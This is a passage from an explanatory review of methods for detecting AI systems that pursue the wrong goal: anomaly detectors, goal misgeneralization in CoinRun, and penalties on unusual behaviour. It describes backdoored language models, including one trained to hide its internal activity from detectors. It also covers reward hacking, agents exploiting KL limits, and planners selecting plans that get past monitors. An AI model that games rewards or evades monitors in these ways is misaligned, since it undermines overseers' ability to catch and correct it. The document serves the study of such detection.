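Suppose the model predicts that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The predicted pictures don't change, but the original explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Christiano argues that even a replica accurate to the last atom would count as an anomaly. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. In the theft, a huge disturbance happened to end with an identical arrangement.

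This differs from the novelty scores discussed so far, which measure how unusual an input is. A model may process a strange input in the ordinary way, so a burrito with a new wrapper could pass if the model recognised it as safe for the usual reasons. A model may also process an ordinary-looking input in a strange way.

The proposal is consistent with the proof about identical inputs because the model receives information about the situation and the planned actions, which can differ even when the predicted pictures are the same. If the model has no information about the theft, or doesn't represent its consequences, its calculation will look normal.

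Christiano's simplest version assumes that there are N separate reasons why the diamond may appear safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in the training data. The designers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe the bad ones have a total probability below ε. They call a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector flags a new case if its reason is missing from at least one plausibly good set.

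Suppose the diamond appears safe in every training case. In 95% of them nobody tries to steal it, in 4.9% guards stop a thief, and in 0.1% someone tampers with the cameras. With ε at 0.5%, a plausibly good set of reasons must account for at least 99.5% of cases, so it has to include both harmless reasons but can leave out tampering. The detector therefore flags tampering and passes cases where guards stop a thief.

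Now suppose guards stop a thief in only 0.3% of cases, and nobody tries in 99.6%. "Nobody tries" is then a plausibly good set by itself, so the detector flags a successful defence as well as tampering. The designers could prevent this false alarm by lowering ε to 0.2%, if they were confident that bad reasons were that rare.

If the training data contain no attempted thefts, a successful defence is as new as tampering, so changing ε can't help. Christiano acknowledges that the detector might flag a creative defence as readily as a deception. In a comment on the version posted by paulfchristiano (2022), Vaniver argued that important cases are typically like this, because people often want a system to do something for unusual reasons, such as finding a safe cure for cancer.

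Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. A new defence keeps the diamond in place, so both sensors still give normal readings for that reason. If a thief tampers with both sensors, their readings agree because of the tampering. The detector would accept new causes of the diamond's safety but still require the two readings to agree because the diamond is safe. This might separate a new defence from tampering, but Christiano had mostly set the details aside until ARC had a better account of explanations.

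The whole proposal needs such an account, but in 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation for a model's behaviour. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the necessary explanations would be impossible, but he still thought researchers could learn a good deal from simpler tests on existing networks.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

EleutherAI, a research organisation, created suitable test models in 2023 by training language models to answer questions in two ways. The models were trained to answer as accurately as they could if a question began with the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule, which sometimes gave the right answer, if it began with Bob. A detector has to identify which way the model is answering without being given examples of questions that begin with Bob.

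Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this task harder. In the original version, a detector could succeed just by recognising the name Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 names for accurate answers and 16 for the unreliable rules. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the "Alice" names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. They compared the two versions using one detector on one model. With the extra names, it did the same or worse on every set of questions except one on modular arithmetic, which suggests that the original names had helped it.

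Johnston and colleagues tested versions of two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have explanations of the kind Christiano wanted, so they used statistics of the models' internal activity. One detector, which measured the Mahalanobis distance from the activity on trusted questions, had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The best averages were 0.852 and 0.762 for detectors trained only on trusted questions, and 0.936 and 0.791 for detectors that also had access to the unlabelled test questions.

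These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average and best AUROC across detectors for four of them.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

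The best scores somewhat overstate how useful the detectors would be in practice, because someone using one on unlabelled cases wouldn't know in advance which would do best. Some failures on other tasks occurred simply because Llama had not properly learned to answer in two ways, but it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment. Sentiment is the clearer failure of the two, because the population questions also had an unintended and extreme change in the share of "true" answers between the easy and hard questions.

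Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions where the unreliable rule gave the accurate answer from those where it did not. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on the first group and 0.790 on the second, so it was no better at detecting the rule when the rule gave an inaccurate answer. Flagging a correct answer reached by an unreliable rule is a success for a detector of unusual reasoning, but it would be a false alarm for a detector of outcomes outside a goal.

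Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses will probably need better methods and tests. The tasks were simple and the unusual behaviour was artificial, so the detectors could perform quite differently elsewhere and might even do no better than chance.

A newer method measures something closer to a shared cause. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a network's weights. After each change, they record the network's loss on trusted examples and on the new case, using the network's original output as the answer for the new case. If the same internal machinery produces both outputs, the losses should tend to rise and fall together. The basic score is

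score = average over trusted examples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on the new case)

where a low value indicates an anomaly.

They tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network. One language model answered helpfully unless the user's biography suggested a software engineer, in which case it produced a hostile phrase. The new score detected the hostile responses with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the earlier methods tested. On a model trained to make its internal activity look normal during such responses, the new score reached 1.000, while the earlier methods ranged from 0.365 to 0.910.

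These results are much stronger, but the method requires more computation and a set of examples on which people trust both the network's answers and its reasoning. The method also separated photographs of house numbers from images of the objects an image network had learned to recognise. This is a success if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests that harmless new inputs could still cause false alarms.

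Backdoors may also be easier to detect than a wrongly learned goal, because the attacker adds a second mechanism to a network that otherwise works normally. Suppose instead that a system has learned to accept anything that looks like a burrito. This rule gave the right answer throughout training, so people have included its decisions among the trusted examples. The system accepts a poisoned burrito for the same reason it accepted the trusted ones, so comparing the decisions would not reveal the error. A detector might still find the error by examining a separate world model that represented the poison. The system's own features would not be enough if they left out what mattered, as can happen when an agent learns to reach a coin without learning to represent it.

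## A test with a trained agent: the coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters and obstacles, to reach a coin. It allows a direct test of premise 4, that a novelty score rises more with differences that matter to the goal than with harmless ones. Agents trained on CoinRun can learn the wrong goal, and a coin in an unusual place exposes the mistake. The coin is visible on the screen, so premise 3 holds for any detector that receives the same picture as the agent.

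The misplaced coin is a new combination of familiar features, like the peanut burrito for an allergic person. Coins, ledges and monsters all appear in training, but a coin far from the end of the level does not.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that lead to reward. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The game generated many different levels, so an agent could not just memorise a route. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

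Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past monsters and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction matters for detection because an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal may show no hesitation.

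Two further experiments examined what the agent had learned. The first tested the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward from the current situation. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In the second, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

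Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This remedy is easy to apply, but a designer has to realise beforehand that the coin's position needs to vary.

In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. As with the cat at the park gate, both objects were new to the agent, so a perfect novelty detector could have flagged both without showing which one the designers wanted.

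### Asking an expert for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent could recognise when it needed help. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert agent, which stood in for a human supervisor, on levels with the coin in random places.

The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a program computed a score meant to show whether the situation was unfamiliar. If the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the weak agent's next action. Asking for help carried no penalty, so Trinh and colleagues recorded how often the agent asked and compared methods that asked equally often.

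Five of the scores measured the agent's uncertainty about what to do. The agent gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose it gives 0.7 to jumping, 0.2 to running right and 0.1 to running left, then runs right. Three of the scores are the highest probability, 0.7, the probability of the chosen action, 0.2, and the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is about 1.16 bits. A low value of either probability, or a high entropy, triggers a request for help. The other two scores use the network's raw outputs for the most probable action and the chosen action, before they are converted into probabilities.

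Trinh and colleagues also used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It trains a neural network φ to place familiar inputs as close as possible to a central point c, so that they fit inside a small sphere. The novelty score of a new input x is its distance from the centre:

score = ‖φ(x) − c‖

The detector learned from what the weak agent encountered on the training levels. One version received the raw image, and the other received features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. Trinh and colleagues expected a coin in the middle of a level to get a high score, and the agent to ask for help as soon as the coin appeared.

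### What triggered the requests

With every score, an agent that asked for help reached the coin more often than one that never asked, even if it asked very rarely. The five uncertainty scores did about equally well.

But when Trinh and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that an agent using these scores rarely asked when it was near the coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. They suggest that the agent was reacting to the level not ending as usual. In training, reaching the coin beside the wall had always ended the level, so standing at the wall with the game still running was unfamiliar, and the scores responded to that novelty too late for the agent to avoid its mistake.

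The rate of asking also suggests that the misplaced coin had little effect on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues set thresholds from the training levels, and a threshold that would have flagged 20% of steps there flagged very close to 20% on the new levels. If the agent had become much less certain overall, the share would have risen.

Deep SVDD did only slightly better than the uncertainty scores when given raw images, and clearly better when given the agent's features. But asking at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as Deep SVDD with features and significantly better than the uncertainty scores.

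Random requests are so useful partly because some are likely to come while the coin is in view. Suppose the coin is in view for 20 steps. An agent that asks for advice on a random 10% of steps has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of asking at least once before the coin is out of view, while an agent that asks only at the wall has no chance. One step of advice may not be enough to reach the coin, but advice is more useful before the mistake than after it.

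The feature-based detector also requested help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its good results are therefore weak evidence that it detected anything relevant. The general finding that asking for help beats not asking is also weak evidence of detection, because an expert who knows the way improves results even when requests are random.

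### Policies trained on the new levels

To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a policy chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One policy received the raw image and the other the weak agent's features. Neither is a realistic detector, since both were trained on the new levels, but they did far better than all the other methods and even better than the expert playing alone.

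The table shows how often each policy asked for help.

| Input to the policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given raw images asked only when the coin was present, so the images contained enough information to time requests well. The policy given the agent's features asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent as when it was present. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. A sizable share of levels had the coin on a ledge, so asking there often led to the coin even if the policy could not detect it.

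Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin. During training, the agent could collect every reward by going right, so it did not have to learn what a coin looks like, just as Li and colleagues' network did not have to learn to tell dogs from cats. If the features leave the coin out, the uncertainty scores cannot reflect it, because the network computes its action probabilities from those features.

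The evidence for this diagnosis is good but indirect. The features might contain weak information about the coin that was harder for the policy to use than information about the ledges. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent, which was different from this one, missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible coin in the same place, so the coin may have had some influence on its actions. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct check.

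This diagnosis can't explain why Deep SVDD did poorly with raw images, since the coin was in its input. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters, all of which vary from level to level. If so, premise 4 failed because harmless variation outweighed the one difference that mattered.

Trinh and colleagues tested only one game and one anomaly detector. A larger object might have been easier to detect, and a detector built on a large pretrained network might have done better, as such networks did on photographs. Their experiment is a clear example of premise 4 failing in an agent, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

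### Nineteen other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The final version appeared as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where YRC stands for "yield and request control". A novice agent that has mastered the training tasks faces new ones, and a separate rule decides at each step whether the novice or an expert should act. The rule's designers have no access to the expert or the new tasks.

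In this benchmark, help has a price. Each step of help lowers the score by

α · R̄

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α, between 0 and 1, sets how expensive help is. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α at 0.5, a novice that reaches the goal with 20 steps of help scores 10 − 20 × 0.1, or 8. With α at 1, handing over all 50 steps leaves a score of zero. Danesh and colleagues combined results over several values of α, because different users will put different prices on an expert's time.

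Of the 23 methods compared, including Deep SVDD with several kinds of input, none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Deep SVDD did well in a grid puzzle where stepping into lava is fatal. With the novice's features and action probabilities as input, it performed nearly as well as policies trained on the new tasks.

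The robot tasks were much harder. On a packing task, the best practical method reached 0.73, while even the weakest policy trained on the new tasks reached 0.83. On the other four robot tasks, the trained policies were ahead by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

Danesh and colleagues tested whether badly chosen thresholds explained the poor results. They tuned the settings of each environment's best method under the real test conditions, which made little difference except in two games, one of them CoinRun. Replacing the method with a policy trained on the new tasks brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a rule. But some of the improvement may come from the policies' training on the new tasks, which no threshold method had.

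The benchmark also gives some support to the diagnosis from CoinRun. In 15 of 19 environments, policies trained on the new tasks did better when they received raw observations than when they received only the novice's features or action probabilities. The novice's features apparently often lack information about when the novice needs help. The difference was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the observations are simple enough for the novice's features to capture most of what matters.

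The comparison between Deep SVDD and the uncertainty scores is less reliable. The first version of the work reports that the uncertainty scores did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments. But in its main text, the detector flags inputs far from the centre of the sphere, while in its appendix, it asks for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code followed the appendix, it asked for help with the most familiar inputs.

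The benchmark is also a less direct test of a goal's boundary than Trinh and colleagues' experiment. Its version of CoinRun moves the novice from easy levels to hard ones instead of moving the coin. Other environments have larger grids, or objects with new shapes and colours. A novice may fail in these tests because the task is too hard, even if it has learned the right goal. A detector that caught such failures would be useful, but it might still miss an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

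### Changing the training instead

Other researchers have tried to prevent goal misgeneralization during training, which would leave less for a detector to catch. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that aims to minimise an agent's largest regret on any level, measured in lost reward. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in 10,000. An agent that always goes right loses at most one ten-thousandth of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret on that one level may be the full 10 points, which minimax regret training has to reduce. This still requires levels in which the intended and wrong goals lead to different results.

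Agents could also earn low reward on such levels because they are incompetent, so the study also checks what they do. In one game, adapted from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse earns rewards for opening chests and needs one key for each. The levels that separate the goal of opening chests from the goal of collecting keys have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably learned to collect keys for their own sake.

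*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how they trained it. The study tests agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 environments outside its training distribution. It focuses on sequences of training stages with different goals, whose combined effect on an agent's later behaviour had received comparatively little study.

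## When a planner chooses what the detector sees

CoinRun placed its coins at random, regardless of what a detector would miss. A planner instead carries out whichever plan scores best on its own measure, and premise 5 is that a novelty score still works under this kind of selection.

### Steps, outcomes and inputs

A detector could score the steps of a plan, such as buying a tortilla, or the plan's outcome, such as a burrito on a plate. It could also score the inputs the system receives along the way, such as pictures from a kitchen camera. A low score on one doesn't guarantee a low score on the others.

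Suppose every burrito recipe in the training data includes the step "add a pinch of salt". A plan that repeats this step 200 times contains no unfamiliar step, but the burrito would be inedible. A detector that scores the whole sequence could flag the repetition, but it would also raise many false alarms, because almost any long plan is new as a whole. Conversely, a plan in which a drone flies the ingredients in through the kitchen window contains an unfamiliar step but produces an ordinary burrito.

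Inputs can be strange for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as steam on the camera lens. They also arrive late, because a system can score the steps and the predicted outcome before it acts but gets a picture only afterward. The CoinRun agents that asked for help at the far wall had this problem, since they had already passed the coin.

### Conservative planning

Arbital proposes conservative planning, in which a system prefers the usual ways of reaching a goal, or ways that resemble plans people have approved. In one example, a system watches human players run around in a video game, then controls a figure that has to move a box to the end of a room. The figure can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground, as the players did. The box ends up in the same place either way, so the preference affects only how it gets there.

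A conservative planner, which avoids unusual steps, could be useful when another safeguard fails. Suppose designers limit a system's side effects, but their measure of side effects has a loophole that allows the system to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. A conservative planner would avoid this plan because it includes unusual steps, such as taking stars apart for material. But familiar steps can also lead to bad outcomes. Arbital suggests that a conservative planner whose goal is smiling faces might give people heroin instead of inventing a new drug.

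As in the earlier nanomachine example, a system could show unusual steps to a person instead of avoiding them. The figure could then fly if the person saw no harm in it.

Arbital also warns that a powerful planner might find loopholes in the definition of "conservative". Even a narrow concept could include a few dangerous cases, and a planner looking for an extreme value of something might pick those. One suggested remedy is to treat a plan as unusual if it is the only conservative plan with the property the planner wants. This is hard to define, because every plan the system chooses is special at least in having been chosen.

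### How selection changes the error rate

Suppose a planner considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 1% are bad. A detector catches 99% of the bad plans and passes 90% of the good ones, so 100 bad plans and 891,000 good ones pass. If the system picked a passing plan at random, it would pick a bad one about once in 9,000 times.

Suppose the planner picks the passing plan with the highest score on its own measure, such as burritos per hour. Let the scores of good plans follow N(0,1) and those of bad plans N(5,1), and let the detector's chance of missing a bad plan be independent of the plan's score. The highest score among the 891,000 good plans will typically be about 4.8, and the highest among the 100 bad ones about 7.5. The chance that the planner picks a good plan is less than one in a million.

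The detector's error rates are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the assumption that bad plans do better on the planner's measure. The table shows how the results vary with their average advantage.

| Average advantage of bad plans | Chance that the top passing plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | over 99.9999% |

If bad plans have no scoring advantage, selection is harmless, because the top plan is no more likely to be bad than a random one. If bad plans scored lower than good ones, selection would help. Selection would also be harmless if the detector missed only bad plans that scored below, say, 4, because some good plan would almost certainly score higher.

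An advantage of 5 standard deviations is large, and I chose no real system to match it.

The advantage may be much smaller in real systems, but bad plans plausibly have some advantage whenever the planner's measure leaves out what makes them bad. For example, a kitchen that skips refrigeration can produce burritos more cheaply, so a planner that counts only cost will favour it.

Searching more plans makes the problem worse. If the planner in the original example considered only 1,000 plans, the top passing plan would be bad about 9% of the time, because usually no bad plan would get past the detector. With a million plans, at least one bad plan would almost certainly get past. Even if the detector caught 99.99% of bad plans, the top passing plan would still be bad about 43% of the time.

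Showing the flagged plans to a person would not help, because the detector passed the winning plan. The planner could instead choose at random from the best tenth of the passing plans. That tenth contains 89,110 plans, of which at most 100 are bad, so the chance of choosing a bad one is at most about 1 in 891. This approach, called quantilization, limits risk in the same way as Taylor's bound on unnatural burritos, but it gives up some of the benefit of finding the best plan.

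### Penalising unusual states

Reward hacking is a well-known version of this problem in reinforcement learning. An agent does well on a proxy, the reward its designers wrote down or trained a model to give, but badly on the true reward, which represents what they wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing and reasonable way of acting. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces, and reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

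In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is for short commutes and the proxy reward is for high average speed, which are correlated in ordinary traffic. But cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moves freely, which raises the average speed, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

In another simulation, familiar steps can lead to an unfamiliar outcome. An agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on saving money. The agent can stay close to the base policy at every step, giving only slightly less insulin, and still bring the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

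Laidlaw and colleagues compared a penalty on unusual actions with a penalty on unusual combinations of state and action. To estimate how unusual a combination was, they trained a network to distinguish the agent's combinations from the base policy's. They kept retraining the network as the agent changed, so it could adapt in a way that a detector fixed in advance can't.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using one form of each penalty. Higher numbers are better. The fourth task is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

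| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, unusual actions penalised | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, unusual states and actions penalised | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

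The penalty on unusual actions prevented the worst results but didn't improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Including states helped in all four tasks, although the gain in the pandemic task was small compared with training on the true reward. Penalising states alone did poorly in the traffic task, with a reward of −2.18, so actions mattered too. The comparison somewhat overstates how well each penalty works, because it uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

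Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that applies to selected behaviour. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. The quantity χ² measures how much the agent's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. It is 0 if the two are the same and rises steeply when the agent often enters situations that are rare under the base policy. If a situation's share rises from 1% to 10%, and the others shrink in proportion, χ² is about 0.8. If the share rises to 50% instead, χ² is about 24.

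Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the agent could do worse than the base policy.

This comes close to what premise 5 requires, since the inequality holds even for an agent selected in training for its proxy reward. But it offers almost no protection when a planner always carries out a plan that the base policy would have chosen once in a million times. In that case χ² is 999,999, and the proxy gain would have to exceed 600 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain. The guarantee also requires a penalty based on the true states, which sensors may not be able to tell apart.

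### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often use a penalty on unusual actions. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict human text, and train it further to earn reward while keeping its choices close to the base model's. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

log(probability under the new model / probability under the base model)

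over what the new model does. If the new model always does something that the base model would do once in 22,000 times, the divergence is about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this measure becomes unreliable in new situations. A good imitator's predictions of what people would do must be uncertain in a situation it has never encountered, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. An agent seeking reward can exploit this.

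The proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and favours simple ones. For any such hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will do whatever earns a very high reward. Data from before that event cannot distinguish the two, just as no training picture could show what the park gate should do about the cat.

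If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must assign it at least about a millionth of the first's probability. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward adds at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of divergence, however long it continues. The added divergence is small if the event and the reward are both simple to describe.

More training data helps very little. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They show that a dangerous policy can fit within the limit, but not that training will find it. The ideal imitator also cannot run on any real computer, so they looked for a similar effect in an ordinary language model.

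They used Mixtral, an open language model, to play both a teacher and a student in a conversation. They trained the teacher to earn reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and gave it a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The reward program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5.

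The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. Those replies set a pattern that made further empty replies more probable under the base model, so each additional one used little of the budget. In longer conversations with a budget of 20 nats, an even larger share of the teacher's replies were empty.

Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and picked the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept silent like this. If they are right, the trained teacher was much further from human behaviour than from the model that imitated humans.

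The experiment is small, and silence is a mild failure. The result supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern with little effort, but it doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.4, and asks a person for help the remaining 0.3 of the time. If the set contains the true description of how the people it imitates behave, an agent's divergence from those people is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. An agent kept within a given divergence of the imitator can then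 never do something those people would certainly not do. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent may sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting.

### Outliers in a reward model

The best evidence that a novelty score can help under optimisation comes from work on reward models. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses where people have marked the better one, then train a language model to write responses that get high rewards. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher rewards, and the language model then writes long, repetitive answers.

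Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such misleading information from the reward model's features. Their training method maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S given Y)

Here X is the pair of responses, S is the features, Y is the human preference, and I is the amount of information one variable carries about another. The first term rewards features that predict the preference. The second penalises them for carrying other information about the responses, and β sets the size of the penalty.

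They then used GPT-4 to identify reward hacking from a list of common signs, such as excessive caution, straying from the user's request, and repetitive text. In this feature space, most of the responses it flagged lay far from those the language model generated before reinforcement learning. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, a measure of such outliers rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700, which could serve as a signal to stop training.

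Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this observation into a penalty. They computed the Mahalanobis distance of each new response from the earlier responses and trained the language model to maximise

reward − γ · distance

Suppose γ is 0.5. A response with a reward of 10 and a distance of 3 scores 8.5, while one with a reward of 14 and a distance of 12 scores 8. If γ were 0.1, the second response would score higher, 12.8 to 9.7.

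The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fairest test of the novelty score compares training with and without the distance penalty, using the same type of reward model. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the table shows how often the version with the penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost |
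|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 39.2% / 16.3% | 28.2% / 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.0% / 20.3% | 31.5% / 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% / 19.6% | 31.5% / 28.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 43.6% / 17.9% | 25.8% / 20.8% |

The gains were larger on the harmlessness prompts, where some reward hacking remained without the penalty. The distance penalty also did better than a KL penalty, especially on helpfulness prompts, where it won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the distance penalty letting the language model choose unusual words, as long as the features of the whole response stay familiar. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar advantage in looking beyond single actions.

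The results are good evidence because an ordinary feature distance still helped even though the language model was being optimized for higher reward throughout training. The link between outliers and reward hacking also appeared with all four models on 15 datasets.

But the success depended on the features. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking. The features that worked came from people's judgments about which responses were better, so the score had information about which differences matter. A detector trained only on unlabelled examples would lack that information. The choice of distance also mattered, since Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones in a test on one model and dataset.

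GPT-4 both identified the reward hacking and judged the final responses, so a response that misled it could count as normal in the first test and as a win in the second. The list of signs covered kinds of reward hacking that researchers already knew about, most of them visible in the text. Neither study tested whether the distance would flag a response that reads well but gives subtly harmful advice, or whether it would accept a response that is excellent in a new way. A stronger optimiser might also find responses that exploit the reward model but stay close to familiar ones, where the penalty is small.

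## Scoring disagreement about the goal instead

A system can keep several goal hypotheses, each a goal concept that fits its examples, and check whether a new outcome meets the goal under each one. If the answer is the same under every hypothesis, the system uses that answer. If the hypotheses disagree, the examples don't settle whether the outcome meets the goal, and the system can ask a person or look for another plan. A disagreement score measures how evenly the hypotheses split, regardless of how familiar the input is.

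### Four rules for the same numbers

Four rules fit the answers in the earlier number example (yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, no to 4, 14 and 28): all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, primes from 3 to 19, and only the four positive examples. For any number, a simple novelty score is its distance to the nearest positive example, and a simple disagreement score is how many of the six pairs of rules classify it differently.

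| Number | Distance | All odd | Odd, 3 to 19 | Prime, 3 to 19 | Only these four | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | yes | yes | no | no | 4 |
| 23 | 4 | yes | no | no | no | 3 |
| 100 | 81 | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The number 4 is more familiar than 11 by distance, but all four rules exclude 4 and three of them admit 11. The number 12, which nobody labelled, has the same distance as 4, and every rule excludes it too. The numbers 9 and 23 also have the same distance, although the second rule admits 9 and excludes 23. The number 100 has the greatest distance in the table, but nobody needs to label it.

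Disagreement also helps the system choose questions. Asking about 9 eliminates two rules whatever the answer. If the answer is yes, asking about 23 decides between the two remaining rules, and if it is no, asking about 11 does. If the system instead asked about a very strange odd number, such as 9^999, a no would eliminate only "all odd numbers".

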